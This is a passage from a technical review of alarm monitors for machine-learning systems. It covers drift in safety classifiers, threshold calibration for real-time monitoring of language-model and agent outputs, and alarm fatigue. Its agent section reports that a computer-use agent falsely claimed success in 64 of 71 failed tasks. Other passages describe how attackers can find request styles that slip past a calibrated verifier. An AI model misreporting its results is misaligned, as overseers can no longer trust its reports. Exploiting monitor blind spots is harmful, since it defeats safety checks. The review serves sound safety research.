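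Each of the 800 tests had 500 harmless requests followed by 300 changed texts, such as paraphrased harmful requests or requests in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. Half the tests used a window of 200 scores instead of 100. Leong counted a test as a success if the warning came after the change and the monitor gave no alarm in a parallel stream without a change. 86.8% of the tests succeeded, and the rest failed because of false alarms, since the monitor eventually warned in all 800.

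The average delay was 39.7 texts with a window of 100, but it depended on the classifier and the kind of change. Averaged over both window sizes, the delay was 28 texts for DeBERTa with paraphrased requests and 94 for Llama Guard with Singlish.

The false alarm rate per stream of 500 unchanged texts ranged from 2% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. A service that checks 10,000 texts a day would process 20 such streams, so it could expect about two false alarms every five days with Text-Moderation and about two a day with DeBERTa. Leong notes that some texts were used both to set the threshold and to measure the false alarms, so the rates on new text may differ.

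Leong stresses that these results measure how well the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The texts before the change were harmless and those after it were mostly harmful, so a classifier that labelled every text correctly would also have triggered the alarm. Deliberate evasion is harder to detect from scores, because a text that evades the classifier can receive an ordinary score.

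After an alarm, a second component tries to make the classifier's predictions reliable again. It uses conformal prediction to produce sets of labels that should contain the true label 90% of the time, giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new texts. To measure resemblance, it trains a simple model to tell old texts from new ones by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that the classifier uses to represent the texts.

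This attempt failed for three of the four classifiers under all three kinds of change Leong tried. The simple model separated old and new texts perfectly, so every calibration example looked equally unlike the new texts and received the same minimum weight. The operator got no warning of the failure. The table shows how often the label sets contained the true label when the new texts were paraphrased harmful requests.

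| Classifier | Before the change | After it, without reweighting | After it, with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

The test was unusually hard, because all the calibration examples were harmless and all the new texts had the label "harmful". Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised coverage on another kind of change, from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But this version of the method has no coverage guarantee, so an operator would need labelled texts to learn whether it had worked.

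### Harmless shifts and invisible errors

The main objection to monitoring the data is that a shift and a rise in errors can each occur without the other. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, explains how this happens inside a network. The network's internal representation of the images can change without affecting the final layer's output, which causes needless alarms. The outputs can also stay almost the same under changes that later cause failures in some groups of patients.

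In Leong's study, a harmless shift in the data caused many more false alarms. The monitor for DeBERTa had a false alarm rate of 4.3% on one source of harmless requests, but the rate rose to 23.4% when the traffic also included computer code, fiction and longer conversations. Leong had kept only harmless texts with scores of 0.5 or less, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly, so every alarm was needless. Setting the threshold on a representative mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%. This works for variety that the designers know about, but a new kind of harmless request could still trigger the alarm.

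A measure of how far the data has shifted can miss a rise in error. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxic-comment classifier on older news-site comments and tested it on comments from 2017. They measured the change in the text by comparing how often short character sequences occurred. The distance was 0.0775, far below their alarm threshold of 0.30, yet the share of all comments that were toxic and went undetected rose from about 6.5% to 7.7%. Attacks on people's identity had become more common, which barely affected the text as a whole. The average toxicity score also hardly changed, so monitoring it would have given no warning either.

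The rise was only 1.2 percentage points, and part of it may come from a larger number of toxic comments. Xin and colleagues found a rise of 13 points on a collection of difficult hate speech, where the distance was 0.28. A slightly lower threshold would have detected the hate speech, but one low enough to trigger at 0.0775 might give many false alarms.

Monitoring a classifier's confidence can also be misleading. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) imitated an update of the underlying language model by adding random noise to the embeddings that a toxicity classifier receives. The classifier became no better than guessing, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Their formula adds the noise separately to each of about 900 coordinates, which makes it about 60% of an embedding's length, rather than the 2% they report. Measuring the distance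 between old and new embeddings would probably have revealed so large a change.

### Warning before any labels arrive

Supporters of these monitors reply that a signal with known weaknesses is better than none. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) tested whether monitors could detect the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays and found that performance alone was a poor indicator of changes in the data. The paper recommends monitoring the data as well, especially where labels are expensive. It also found that detection depends heavily on the sample size and on which patient features the monitor uses.

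Monitoring the data can also save time, because a test on the loss has to wait for labels. Leong's monitor typically reacted within the first hundred texts after a change. The data can even change before errors increase. Thickening haze alters every image, but Vardal and colleagues' classifier stayed above 70% accuracy in most conditions they tried, so a car could slow down before its sign reader became unreliable.

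### When a distance can stand in for an error level

A distance can limit the rise in error if the relation between the monitored signal and the errors stays the same. Suppose a text classifier is calibrated, which means that a share s of the texts with score s are really unsafe, and that it labels a text unsafe when s is at least 0.5. The probability of an error at score s is then the smaller of s and 1 − s. As s goes from 0 to 1, this probability rises by 0.5 and falls by 0.5, a total movement of 1. The change in the classifier's risk is at most this total movement times the KS distance D between the old and new distributions of scores, so

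|R_new − R_old| ≤ D.

If D is 0.05, the error rate can't have risen by more than 5 percentage points, so a small distance is evidence of safety. But a large distance doesn't show that errors have increased, because the new scores may lie closer to 0 and 1, where a calibrated classifier makes fewer errors.

Establishing this bound takes much more data than raising an alarm. Two samples of 100 scores from the same distribution differ by more than 0.19 about one time in 20, so a window of 100 can't establish that D is below 0.05. With samples of about 1,500 scores, that 0.19 falls to 0.05, and proving a limit of 5 points would take still more.

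The bound also fails if the meaning of a score changes. In the comments that Xin and colleagues studied, average scores stayed almost the same while the classifier missed more toxic comments. This suggests that some toxic comments now received scores that used to indicate harmless ones, a change that no distance between scores can reveal. The monitor of Vardal and colleagues has a similar limit, because it learned how accuracy depends on haze and blur for one classifier. If engineers replace that classifier, they have to measure the relation again.

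For this reason, Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining a safety classifier, and testing it on labelled data, whenever the language model beneath it changes. A company that makes the update itself knows when to do this without a monitor. A distance alarm is more useful for unannounced changes, where it can prompt the company to label a random sample of recent texts and measure the error directly.

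## Language models and computer-use agents: alarms while the output is produced

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so a monitor that checks the text as it appears can stop a harmful or mistaken answer before the user has seen all of it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a very simple monitor of this kind. Like the driver alert, it warns about the current case, and its designers can choose whether to bound false alarms or misses.

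### One threshold for every step

At each step, the monitor uses a verifier, usually a second model, to score the output so far, given the prompt. A step can be one token (a word or part of a word), one line of a calculation or one reply in a conversation. The score sₜ at step t is a surrogate safety score, such as the estimated probability that the output is safe or correct. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the alarm threshold λ, which is the same at every step. With a threshold of 0.70 and scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.88, the alarm comes at the third step, and the higher fourth score does not cancel it.

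Each complete sequence counts as either safe or unsafe, which gives two risks:

- False alarm risk: Pr[sₜ < λ at some step | the sequence is safe]
- Miss risk: Pr[sₜ ≥ λ at every step | the sequence is unsafe]

Raising λ increases the false alarm risk and lowers the miss risk. Both are rates per sequence.

An alarm occurs exactly when the lowest score in the sequence is below λ. Designers can therefore reduce each calibration sequence to its lowest score, as designers of robot monitors do when they keep only the worst moment of each run.

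### Two rules for choosing the threshold

Suppose the designers have n safe calibration sequences, and k of them would cause an alarm at threshold λ. *Conformal risk control*, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, takes the largest λ for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the permitted false alarm risk.

To see why this works, suppose the designers already had the next safe sequence. They could then choose the largest threshold that causes alarms in at most a share ε of all n + 1 sequences. If the sequences are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so it causes an alarm with probability at most ε. Because the designers can't see the new sequence, they assume it would cause an alarm, which adds 1 to k. This assumption can only lower the threshold, and a lower threshold can only remove alarms. The method also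 works for other bounded losses if moving the threshold in one direction never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the risk can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

Conformal risk control gives a marginal guarantee. For a high-probability guarantee, Schirmer and colleagues use an upper confidence bound, following *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021). For any single threshold λ, the bound U(λ) is at least the true false alarm risk with probability at least 1 − δ. The chosen threshold is the largest λ for which U(λ) ≤ ε.

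Trying many thresholds doesn't multiply the chances of error. Let λ* be the threshold at which the true risk reaches ε. Since U rises with λ, the designers can choose a threshold above λ* only if U underestimates the risk at λ*. The bound fails at that one threshold with probability at most δ.

Schirmer and colleagues calculate U with the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. It accepts a threshold with k calibration alarms if at least one of these two quantities is below δ:

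- exp(−n · h(k/n, ε)), where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]
- e · Pr[B ≤ k], where B is the number of alarms in n independent sequences that each cause one with probability ε

### Four calibration alarms, one or none

With 100 safe calibration sequences and a false alarm limit of 5%, conformal risk control allows four alarms, because 5/101 is 4.95%, while five would give 6/101, or 5.94%. The threshold is therefore the fifth-lowest value when the lowest score from each sequence is ranked.

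The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound at 95% confidence allows no alarms. With no alarms, the first quantity is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.006, which is below 0.05. With one alarm, the two quantities are 0.084 and 0.101, both above 0.05. The threshold is therefore the lowest score in the calibration set.

This is stricter than necessary. Bates and colleagues say that designers should always use the exact binomial calculation when the loss can only be 0 or 1, as it is here. At a true rate of 5%, the probability of at most one alarm in 100 is 3.7%, and of at most two is 11.8%, so the exact calculation allows one alarm. The table shows the consequences for independent sequences without ties.

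| Rule | Calibration alarms allowed | Average false alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 5.0% | 44% |
| Exact binomial, 95% confidence | 1 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus, 95% confidence | 0 | 1.0% | 0.6% |

The stricter rules make it very likely that the one monitor a company deploys will stay within the limit. They also lower the threshold, so the monitor misses more unsafe sequences. More data reduces the number of extra misses. With 1,000 safe sequences, conformal risk control allows 49 alarms and the exact calculation allows 38.

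To bound misses instead, the designers calibrate on unsafe sequences and take the *smallest* threshold that passes. With 100 unsafe sequences and a 5% limit, conformal risk control allows four misses.

### Mathematics and harmful conversations

Schirmer and colleagues first tested the monitor on MATH, a collection of mathematical problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A third model, o3-mini, checked each final answer against the known solution. The verifier was a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, trained to judge individual steps of a calculation.

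Both rules kept the false alarm rate within the limits, conformal risk control on average and the upper bound with high confidence. As expected, conformal risk control caught more wrong answers. When they caught a wrong answer, both rules raised the alarm about halfway through it.

Two further tests measured how well the monitors detected harmful text in Anthropic's red-teaming data and in FineHarm. In the red-teaming data, people tried over several turns to make a model behave harmfully, and each conversation is rated by how far the attack succeeded. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored the conversation after every turn. FineHarm contains single exchanges, and its verifier was a small model trained on the same dataset to detect harm token by token. False alarms stayed within the limits on both datasets. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs in FineHarm, but the share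 they caught in the red-teaming data levelled off below 80%.

Schirmer and colleagues conclude that a monitor can only be as good as its verifier. These two datasets are weak evidence for that, because they differ in the kind of text as well as the verifier. A further experiment on MATH is more convincing because it changes only the signal. The researchers replaced the trained verifier with the probabilities Mistral-7B gave to its own tokens, scoring each step by its least probable token. This adds almost no computation, since the model already produces these probabilities. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, the trained verifier caught over 90% of wrong answers, while the token probabilities caught about half.

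A monitor that raised alarms at random in 30% of sequences would catch 30% of the failures. Token probabilities improve on that by only about 20 percentage points, while the trained verifier improves on it by more than 60.

### Adding up the evidence

A single threshold treats one low score as an alarm but ignores a long series of slightly low ones. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, accumulate the scores in a sequential test instead. After each step, they compare how probable the scores so far would be in a failing sequence and in a successful one:

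Mₜ = p(s₁, …, sₜ | failure) / p(s₁, …, sₜ | success).

In a successful sequence, this ratio behaves like the wealth of someone making fair bets, so by Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/ε is at most ε. For a 5% limit, the alarm threshold is 20.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a small classifier for each step. It estimates the probability g of success from the scores so far, and Bayes' rule then gives

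Mₜ = [(1 − g)/g] × [π/(1 − π)],

where π is the overall share of successes. If 80% of sequences succeed and g has fallen to 50%, the ratio is 4. It reaches 20 when g falls to one in six.

Errors in these estimates can break the guarantee. In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, the version with the threshold 1/ε exceeded its false alarm limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral-7B. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold from data, by applying the exact binomial rule to the highest ratio in each successful calibration sequence. The table shows their results at a false alarm limit of 40% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

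| Monitor | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when the verifier's probability of success is below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Ratio, threshold from calibration data | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, threshold from calibration data | 12% | 36% |

The first row shows why a verifier's stated probability can't serve as a false alarm limit. A statement such as "success is less than 40% likely" is about one sequence, while a false alarm limit caps the share of successful sequences that ever get a score that low.

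The simple threshold in the last row is nearly the same method as the upper-bound monitor of Schirmer and colleagues, but the two papers report different results. Sadhuka and colleagues found it slower and much weaker than the accumulated ratio. Schirmer and colleagues found that the two caught wrong answers on MATH about equally well, but the simple threshold raised alarms earlier. On harmful text, the ratio caught more in the red-teaming data and the simple threshold caught more in FineHarm.

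Ties between scores may explain part of the disagreement. For their tool-using agents, Sadhuka and colleagues asked a language model to write a probability as text. If many answers get the same round number, no threshold can separate them, which would also explain a false alarm rate of 12% under a 40% limit. The verifiers in the other paper give finely graded scores.

The papers also measure delay differently. Schirmer and colleagues average it over only the failures a monitor catches, which favours monitors that catch only obvious ones. If one monitor catches 50 failures a quarter of the way through the output, and another catches the same 50 at the same point and 50 more at the very end, their average delays are 25% and 62.5%, even though the second is never later on a failure that both catch. Sadhuka and colleagues report the average number of steps before an alarm in failing sequences.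 This average probably counts a missed failure at its full length and so favours monitors that catch more failures.

The benefit of accumulating evidence across steps also depends on how long a run continues after a fault. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) inserted faults into the runs of software agents and compared a monitor that accumulates evidence with one that looks at each step separately. The accumulating monitor caught 9 percentage points more failures when the run ended within three steps of the fault, and 40 points more when at least nine steps remained. A single threshold is therefore a reasonable choice for short answers, where accumulating evidence helps less.

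Schirmer and colleagues say their method has an advantage over the sequential test because it controls the miss rate, while the test can bound only false alarms. But Sadhuka and colleagues point out that users can swap the test's two hypotheses. The test then measures evidence that a sequence will succeed, and limits how often it wrongly clears a failing one. A sequence that is never cleared counts as a failure, so this version may not give a warning until the sequence ends.

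### Agents that report success when they fail

Computer-use agents operate programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard, often for dozens of steps. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The agent scored 82.9 on average, compared with 72.4 for people. In 64 of its 71 failures it claimed success at the end, and it never used the command for reporting failure.

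Since the agent's own reports were so unreliable, the researchers built an external monitor, CURA, that reads the screenshots, actions and written reasoning without calling another language model. At each step it computes six signals:

- how often the recent reasoning contains phrases such as "try again" or "going in circles"
- how unusual the step's duration, length and effect on the screen are for that type of action
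- how far the next screen differs from a prediction
- how many tokens the agent produced
- how the agent's visits are spread over different screens
- how new the current screen is

The monitor standardizes the signals and adds them into one number Sₜ, with high values indicating trouble. It then keeps a cumulative sum, known as CUSUM, that starts at zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5).

A step with S = 1.5 adds 1 to the sum, and a step with S = 0 subtracts 0.5. The alarm goes off when the sum reaches a threshold, 16.97 for a false alarm limit of 10%. Seventeen troubled steps in a row with S = 1.5 would trigger it. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long good start doesn't delay the alarm the way it would in a monitor that averages over its whole history.

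Kumar and colleagues set the threshold with a procedure from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). They start with a very high threshold and use the exact binomial test to check that the false alarm rate is within the limit. They then lower the threshold step by step until a test fails, and keep the last threshold that passed. They don't need to correct for the number of tests, because the procedure can select an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable one it tests passes, which has a probability of at most 5%. The calibration needs only successful runs.

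The main results, repeated in the appendix, were computed with the same successful runs used to set the thresholds. In a second evaluation, the researchers randomly divided the successful runs into three groups, for fitting the signals, setting the threshold and testing, and repeated this 200 times. The table compares the two evaluations.

| False alarm limit | Failures caught, main results | Failures caught, repeated splits | False alarms on unseen runs | Median lead time, main results |
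|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 24% | 1.9% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 42% | 41% | 5.6% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 61% | 56% | 14.0% | 19 steps |

The false alarm rate on unseen runs exceeded its limit in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of the splits, close to the 5% that the procedure permits. The procedure therefore controls false alarms about as well as it guarantees, but even with a 20% limit the monitor misses about four failures in ten.

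For the failures the monitor catches, the lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the end of the run. It falls as the limit rises, even though raising the limit lowers the threshold, which never delays an alarm. The additional failures caught at higher limits must therefore have much shorter lead times. Half of all failing runs lasted no more than 23 steps, so the median lead of 31 steps at the 10% limit comes from unusually long runs. An alarm 31 steps before the end may also come after the harm, for instance if the agent deleted a file early and then spent a long time looking for it.

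Much of the warning comes from the length of the run alone. At the 10% limit, a rule that warns after 40 steps caught 24 of the 71 failures, while CURA caught 30 with about the same false alarm rate. The difference was larger at the 20% limit, where the rule caught 33 and CURA caught 43. These results favour CURA, but they come from one agent and one benchmark.

CURA works best when an agent visibly struggles. At the 10% limit, it caught 17 of 28 failures in tasks that involved several applications, but only two of nine in the browser and none of five in the document editor and media player. In the missed cases, the agent typically finished quickly and confidently with the wrong result. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan was based on wrong assumptions about style. The agent's behaviour could not have revealed this error, so a monitor would have to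 examine the plan itself.

In *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for coding agents had similarly limited detection. The monitor learns readable rules from past runs. For example, a rule might apply when the agent repeats an earlier action and the action fails. At each step, the monitor checks whether any rule applies and accumulates the results as a bet. In testing, it caught 29 of 98 failures and gave false alarms in 3 of 22 successes (13.6%). With so few successes, the underlying false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%.

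### When the verifier or the judge is wrong

A verifier's mistakes don't invalidate the limit on false alarms, but they make the monitor miss more failures. In an experiment by Dubey, a Gemini model acting as judge detected 55% of failures, compared with the 90% assumed in an earlier analysis. It detected every run in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which the agent had received corrupted information. A separate monitor based on the agent's behaviour detected all the runs with corrupted information. Combining two signals with different weaknesses may therefore help more than calibrating either one more carefully.

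Mistakes in the *labels* are more serious, because the labels define what counts as a false alarm. Suppose the model that labels the calibration data wrongly marks 5% of the safe answers as unsafe, and the verifier gives those answers its lowest scores. They drop out of the safe calibration set, and the designers choose a threshold that causes alarms on 5% of the rest. In use, the monitor also raises alarms on all safe answers of the mislabelled kind, so its true false alarm rate is 5% + 0.95 × 5%, or about 9.8%. The measured rate would still be 5% if the same model labelled the test data.

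The opposite mistake, labelling unsafe sequences as safe, leads to more misses. If four of 100 calibration sequences labelled safe are unsafe and have the lowest scores, they use up all four alarms that conformal risk control allows. The threshold falls to the lowest score among the 96 truly safe sequences, and the average false alarm rate is about 1% instead of 5%. The monitor stays within its limit, but it will let through other unsafe sequences like the four mislabelled ones.

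Both errors are more likely when the verifier and the labelling model tend to misjudge the same outputs. On MATH this risk is small, because o3-mini only had to compare final answers with known solutions. Whether a conversation is harmful is less clear-cut, so a company should have people check a sample of the labels, especially for safe sequences with low scores.

### When deployment differs from calibration

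Schirmer and colleagues assume that calibration and deployment sequences are exchangeable. A change in the mix of ordinary prompts is enough to violate this assumption. Suppose a threshold causes false alarms on 2% of correct answers to easy questions and 20% of correct answers to hard ones. If one in six correct answers in the calibration data is to a hard question, the overall false alarm rate is 5%. If that share rises to half in deployment, the rate becomes 11%, even though neither the model nor the verifier has changed.

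Longer conversations also raise the false alarm rate, because each turn is another chance for one, as is each step of a robot's run. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold ignores how scores change with the step, and suggest separate thresholds for different steps. Designers would then need enough calibration sequences that reach the later steps. The sequential test also requires such sequences, because it trains a classifier for every step.

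Replacing the monitored model can make alarms even less reliable. Dubey calibrated a monitor on an agent that used a Qwen model, then applied it to one that used a Llama model, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs and ranked failing runs above healthy ones only 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. The ranking figure rose to 89% after calibration on the Llama agent. When Kumar and colleagues gave their agent a stronger model for planning, CURA's false alarm rate tripled. They recommend recalibrating whenever the system changes, which is practical because it requires only successful runs.

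Attackers can also adapt to the monitor. A limit on false alarms can still hold when they do, because it depends only on safe sequences, and ordinary users have no reason to change their behaviour. A limit on misses, however, depends on the unsafe sequences, which attackers control. If they find a style of request to which the verifier gives high scores, they can use it every time, and the miss rate can approach 100% despite a calibrated limit of 5%. A company that wants to limit missed attacks would have to keep collecting new ones and recalibrating, and the limit would still cover only attacks like those it had already found.

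## What a warning adds to the safety of a whole system

A monitor can meet its guaranteed miss rate and still prevent few accidents, because a warning helps only if a person or machine responds in time and the response causes no harm of its own.

### Rare dangers and false warnings

The grasp monitor of Luo and colleagues missed 5% of failures and gave false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. Suppose a driver alert had the same rates and 1% of traffic situations were unsafe. In 10,000 situations, the alert would warn in 95 of the 100 unsafe ones and in 1,089 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only about 8% of its warnings would be real. If p is the share of situations that are unsafe, m the miss rate and a the false alarm rate per case, the share of warnings that are real is

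p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a].

The table gives this share for a miss rate of 5%.

| False alarm rate per case | 10% of situations unsafe | 1% unsafe | 0.1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 49% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 91% | 49% | 9% |

Lowering the miss rate hardly changes these figures. With 1% of situations unsafe and an 11% false alarm rate, only 8.4% of warnings would be correct even if the alert missed nothing. When danger is rare, the false alarm rate affects them far more, and the driver alert's guarantee doesn't limit that rate.

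Hospitals have a problem with false alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a widely used model that repeatedly updates each patient's risk. Its alerts were correct 14.5% of the time when counted by hospital stay and about 4% of the time when counted by individual prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. According to the paper, that many false alerts would probably be unsustainable in routine care.

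### How people respond to frequent alarms

Intensive care devices sound about 820 alarms per adult patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. The paper cites earlier studies in which over 80% of alarms required no clinical intervention.

*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* recorded how intensive-care nurses responded to alarms. They dealt effectively with 38.9%, meaning they checked the alarm and then treated the cause or informed a doctor. They silenced, ignored or deactivated the rest, or responded late. After the nurses received a manual on managing alarms, the share rose only to 46.9%.

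If people responded to a driver alert at the first of these rates, an alert that missed 5% of dangers would lead to an effective response in only 37% of them (0.95 × 0.389). This estimate may be too low, because people may respond more often to real alarms than to false ones. But people who silence an alarm also lose its real warnings. A nurse quoted in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who missed a sudden fall in a patient's blood pressure because the alarm was off.

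An override doesn't always mean someone ignored the warning. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore warns against treating overrides as a direct measure of fatigue or unsafe care.

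Some evidence suggests that receiving many alerts makes people respond to them less. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode them more often than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on self-reports and didn't follow the nurses over time, so it can't establish that the number of alerts caused the difference.

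If fewer false alarms do make people more responsive, allowing more misses can make a system safer. At its looser setting, the grasp monitor missed 10% of failures but gave false alarms on only 4% of successes. With 1% of situations unsafe, about 19% of its warnings would be real, compared with 8% at the stricter setting. Suppose drivers heeded 40% of warnings at the stricter setting and 45% at the looser one. They would then respond to 38 of every 100 dangers at the stricter setting and about 40 at the looser one.

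### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose measuring what a monitor does for the system around it. They give each situation a safety return, which measures how safely events unfold after a prediction, and a mission return, which measures how much of its task the system completes. They then average three differences over all situations:

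- **Safety gain:** the safety return with the monitor, minus the safety return without it.
- **Residual hazard:** the safety return with a perfect model, minus the safety return with the monitor.
- **Availability cost:** the mission return without the monitor, minus the mission return with it.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the system without a monitor.

Suppose a warehouse robot without a monitor collides with something on 20 of 1,000 trips. A monitor with a 5% miss rate and an 11% false alarm rate per trip stops the robot on 19 of those 20 trips and on 108 of the 980 safe ones. A trip has a safety return of 1 if there is no collision and a mission return of 1 if the robot makes its delivery. Otherwise each return is 0.

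Without the monitor, the safety and mission returns both average 0.980. If every correct warning prevents a collision, the monitor raises the average safety return to 0.999 and lowers the average mission return to 0.872. The table also shows what happens if nine of the 19 correct warnings come too late, and if another robot then runs into the stationary one in five of the needless stops.

| System | Collisions | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
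|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 20 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Every correct warning works | 1 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.108 |
| Nine warnings come too late | 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.108 |
| Five needless stops also cause collisions | 15 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.108 |

The miss rate is 5% in all three rows with a monitor, but the number of collisions prevented falls from 19 to 5. Both complications are realistic. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. It adds that monitoring gives limited protection if it detects problems too late, or if operators lack the information, time or authority to intervene.

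Guerin and colleagues found a similar gap in a driving simulator. An emergency braking system relied on a neural network to detect a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. A monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects changed implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran 53 simulations with faults such as smoke, sun glare and missing parts of the image.

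| What the evaluation counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured by detector errors, the monitor removed about three-quarters of the hazard with little downside. In the simulated drives, however, it prevented only half the accidents and reduced availability by 80%. Much of the lost availability probably comes from ending each run at the first emergency stop, so that one early false alarm eliminated all the remaining driving time, whereas a real car could set off again. But the simulated car also stopped instantly, which probably made the monitor look more effective than it would be on a road.

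A false alarm can also reduce safety directly. In another test, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone and rejected those that seemed to contain roads or buildings. If it rejected every site, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged on individual sites, but about a third when judged on where the drone would come down, partly because rejecting a good site could leave the drone without a safe alternative.

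### Choosing a threshold for unknown threats

These measures help designers compare alarm thresholds only when the data resemble future conditions. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when designers don't know which threat the system will face. They built 24 monitors from three datasets of small images, two neural networks per dataset and four monitoring methods. Each monitor had to reject the network's wrong predictions and accept its right ones.

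The researchers tested every monitor on nine threats. Three were images of unfamiliar things, three were changes in image quality such as blur, and three were attacks designed to cause errors. For each threat, they set the alarm threshold on four different sets of images:

1. ordinary images only
2. ordinary images and examples of the threat in the test
3. ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats
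4. ordinary images and examples of all nine threats

The test images were always separate from those used to set the threshold. The researchers chose most of the thresholds with one of two criteria. The first, F1, combines the share of errors that the monitor rejects with the share of its rejections that are correct. In early trials it led to a threshold that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments, so the researchers balanced the numbers of right and wrong predictions before using it. The second criterion is the geometric mean

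g = √(share of wrong predictions rejected × share of right predictions accepted).

Thresholds worked best when designers had examples of the threat that the monitor would face, and adding examples of other threats was no substitute. Without examples of that threat, the best approach overall was to use ordinary images alone and maximize g. In one example that Dang and colleagues examined closely, the mixed threats spread out the scores of both right and wrong predictions, which made it harder to find a good threshold. Some attacks cause errors while barely changing the image, whereas other threats change it a great deal without causing errors.

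These results cast doubt on evaluations that report only how well a monitor's scores separate right predictions from wrong ones. Good separation means a suitable threshold exists, but designers may not be able to find it before the threat appears. However, the main comparisons only rank the four approaches, so they don't show how many more errors a poor choice would cause.

The geometric mean also does not depend on how common errors are. A monitor that rejects 90% of wrong predictions and accepts 90% of right ones has g = 0.90, whether errors make up half of all predictions or 1%. When errors make up 1%, only about 8% of its rejections are correct. Designers therefore have to consider the base rate, the harm each kind of error does and how people will respond.

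### When a warning prevents the danger it predicted

Once people act on warnings, the record no longer shows how accurate the warnings were. Suppose a driver alert has a 5% miss rate and drivers face 100 situations that would end in an accident without a warning. The alert warns in 95 of them, and the drivers avoid 76 of those accidents. In the record, those 76 warnings look like false alarms. The other 24 situations end in accidents, five of them without a warning, so the measured miss rate is five out of 24, or about 21%.

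Recalibrating on this record would make the problem worse. The five missed dangers, which the software rated as safe, are now a fifth of the unsafe examples instead of a twentieth. The maker would have to raise the alarm threshold to bring the measured miss rate back to 5%. This would cause more false alarms, even though the alert had worked as intended. Luo and colleagues define the true outcome as what would happen without a warning, but a maker can't observe that after the driver has braked.

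The same thing happens with clinical risk models. Suppose a hospital's model marks 200 patients as likely to need unplanned readmission within 30 days, and half of them would be readmitted without extra care. The hospital gives all 200 an early follow-up appointment, and only 40 are readmitted, so the share of high-risk predictions that come true falls from 50% to 20%. A monitor of average error could raise an alarm because the hospital had used the predictions to prevent readmissions.

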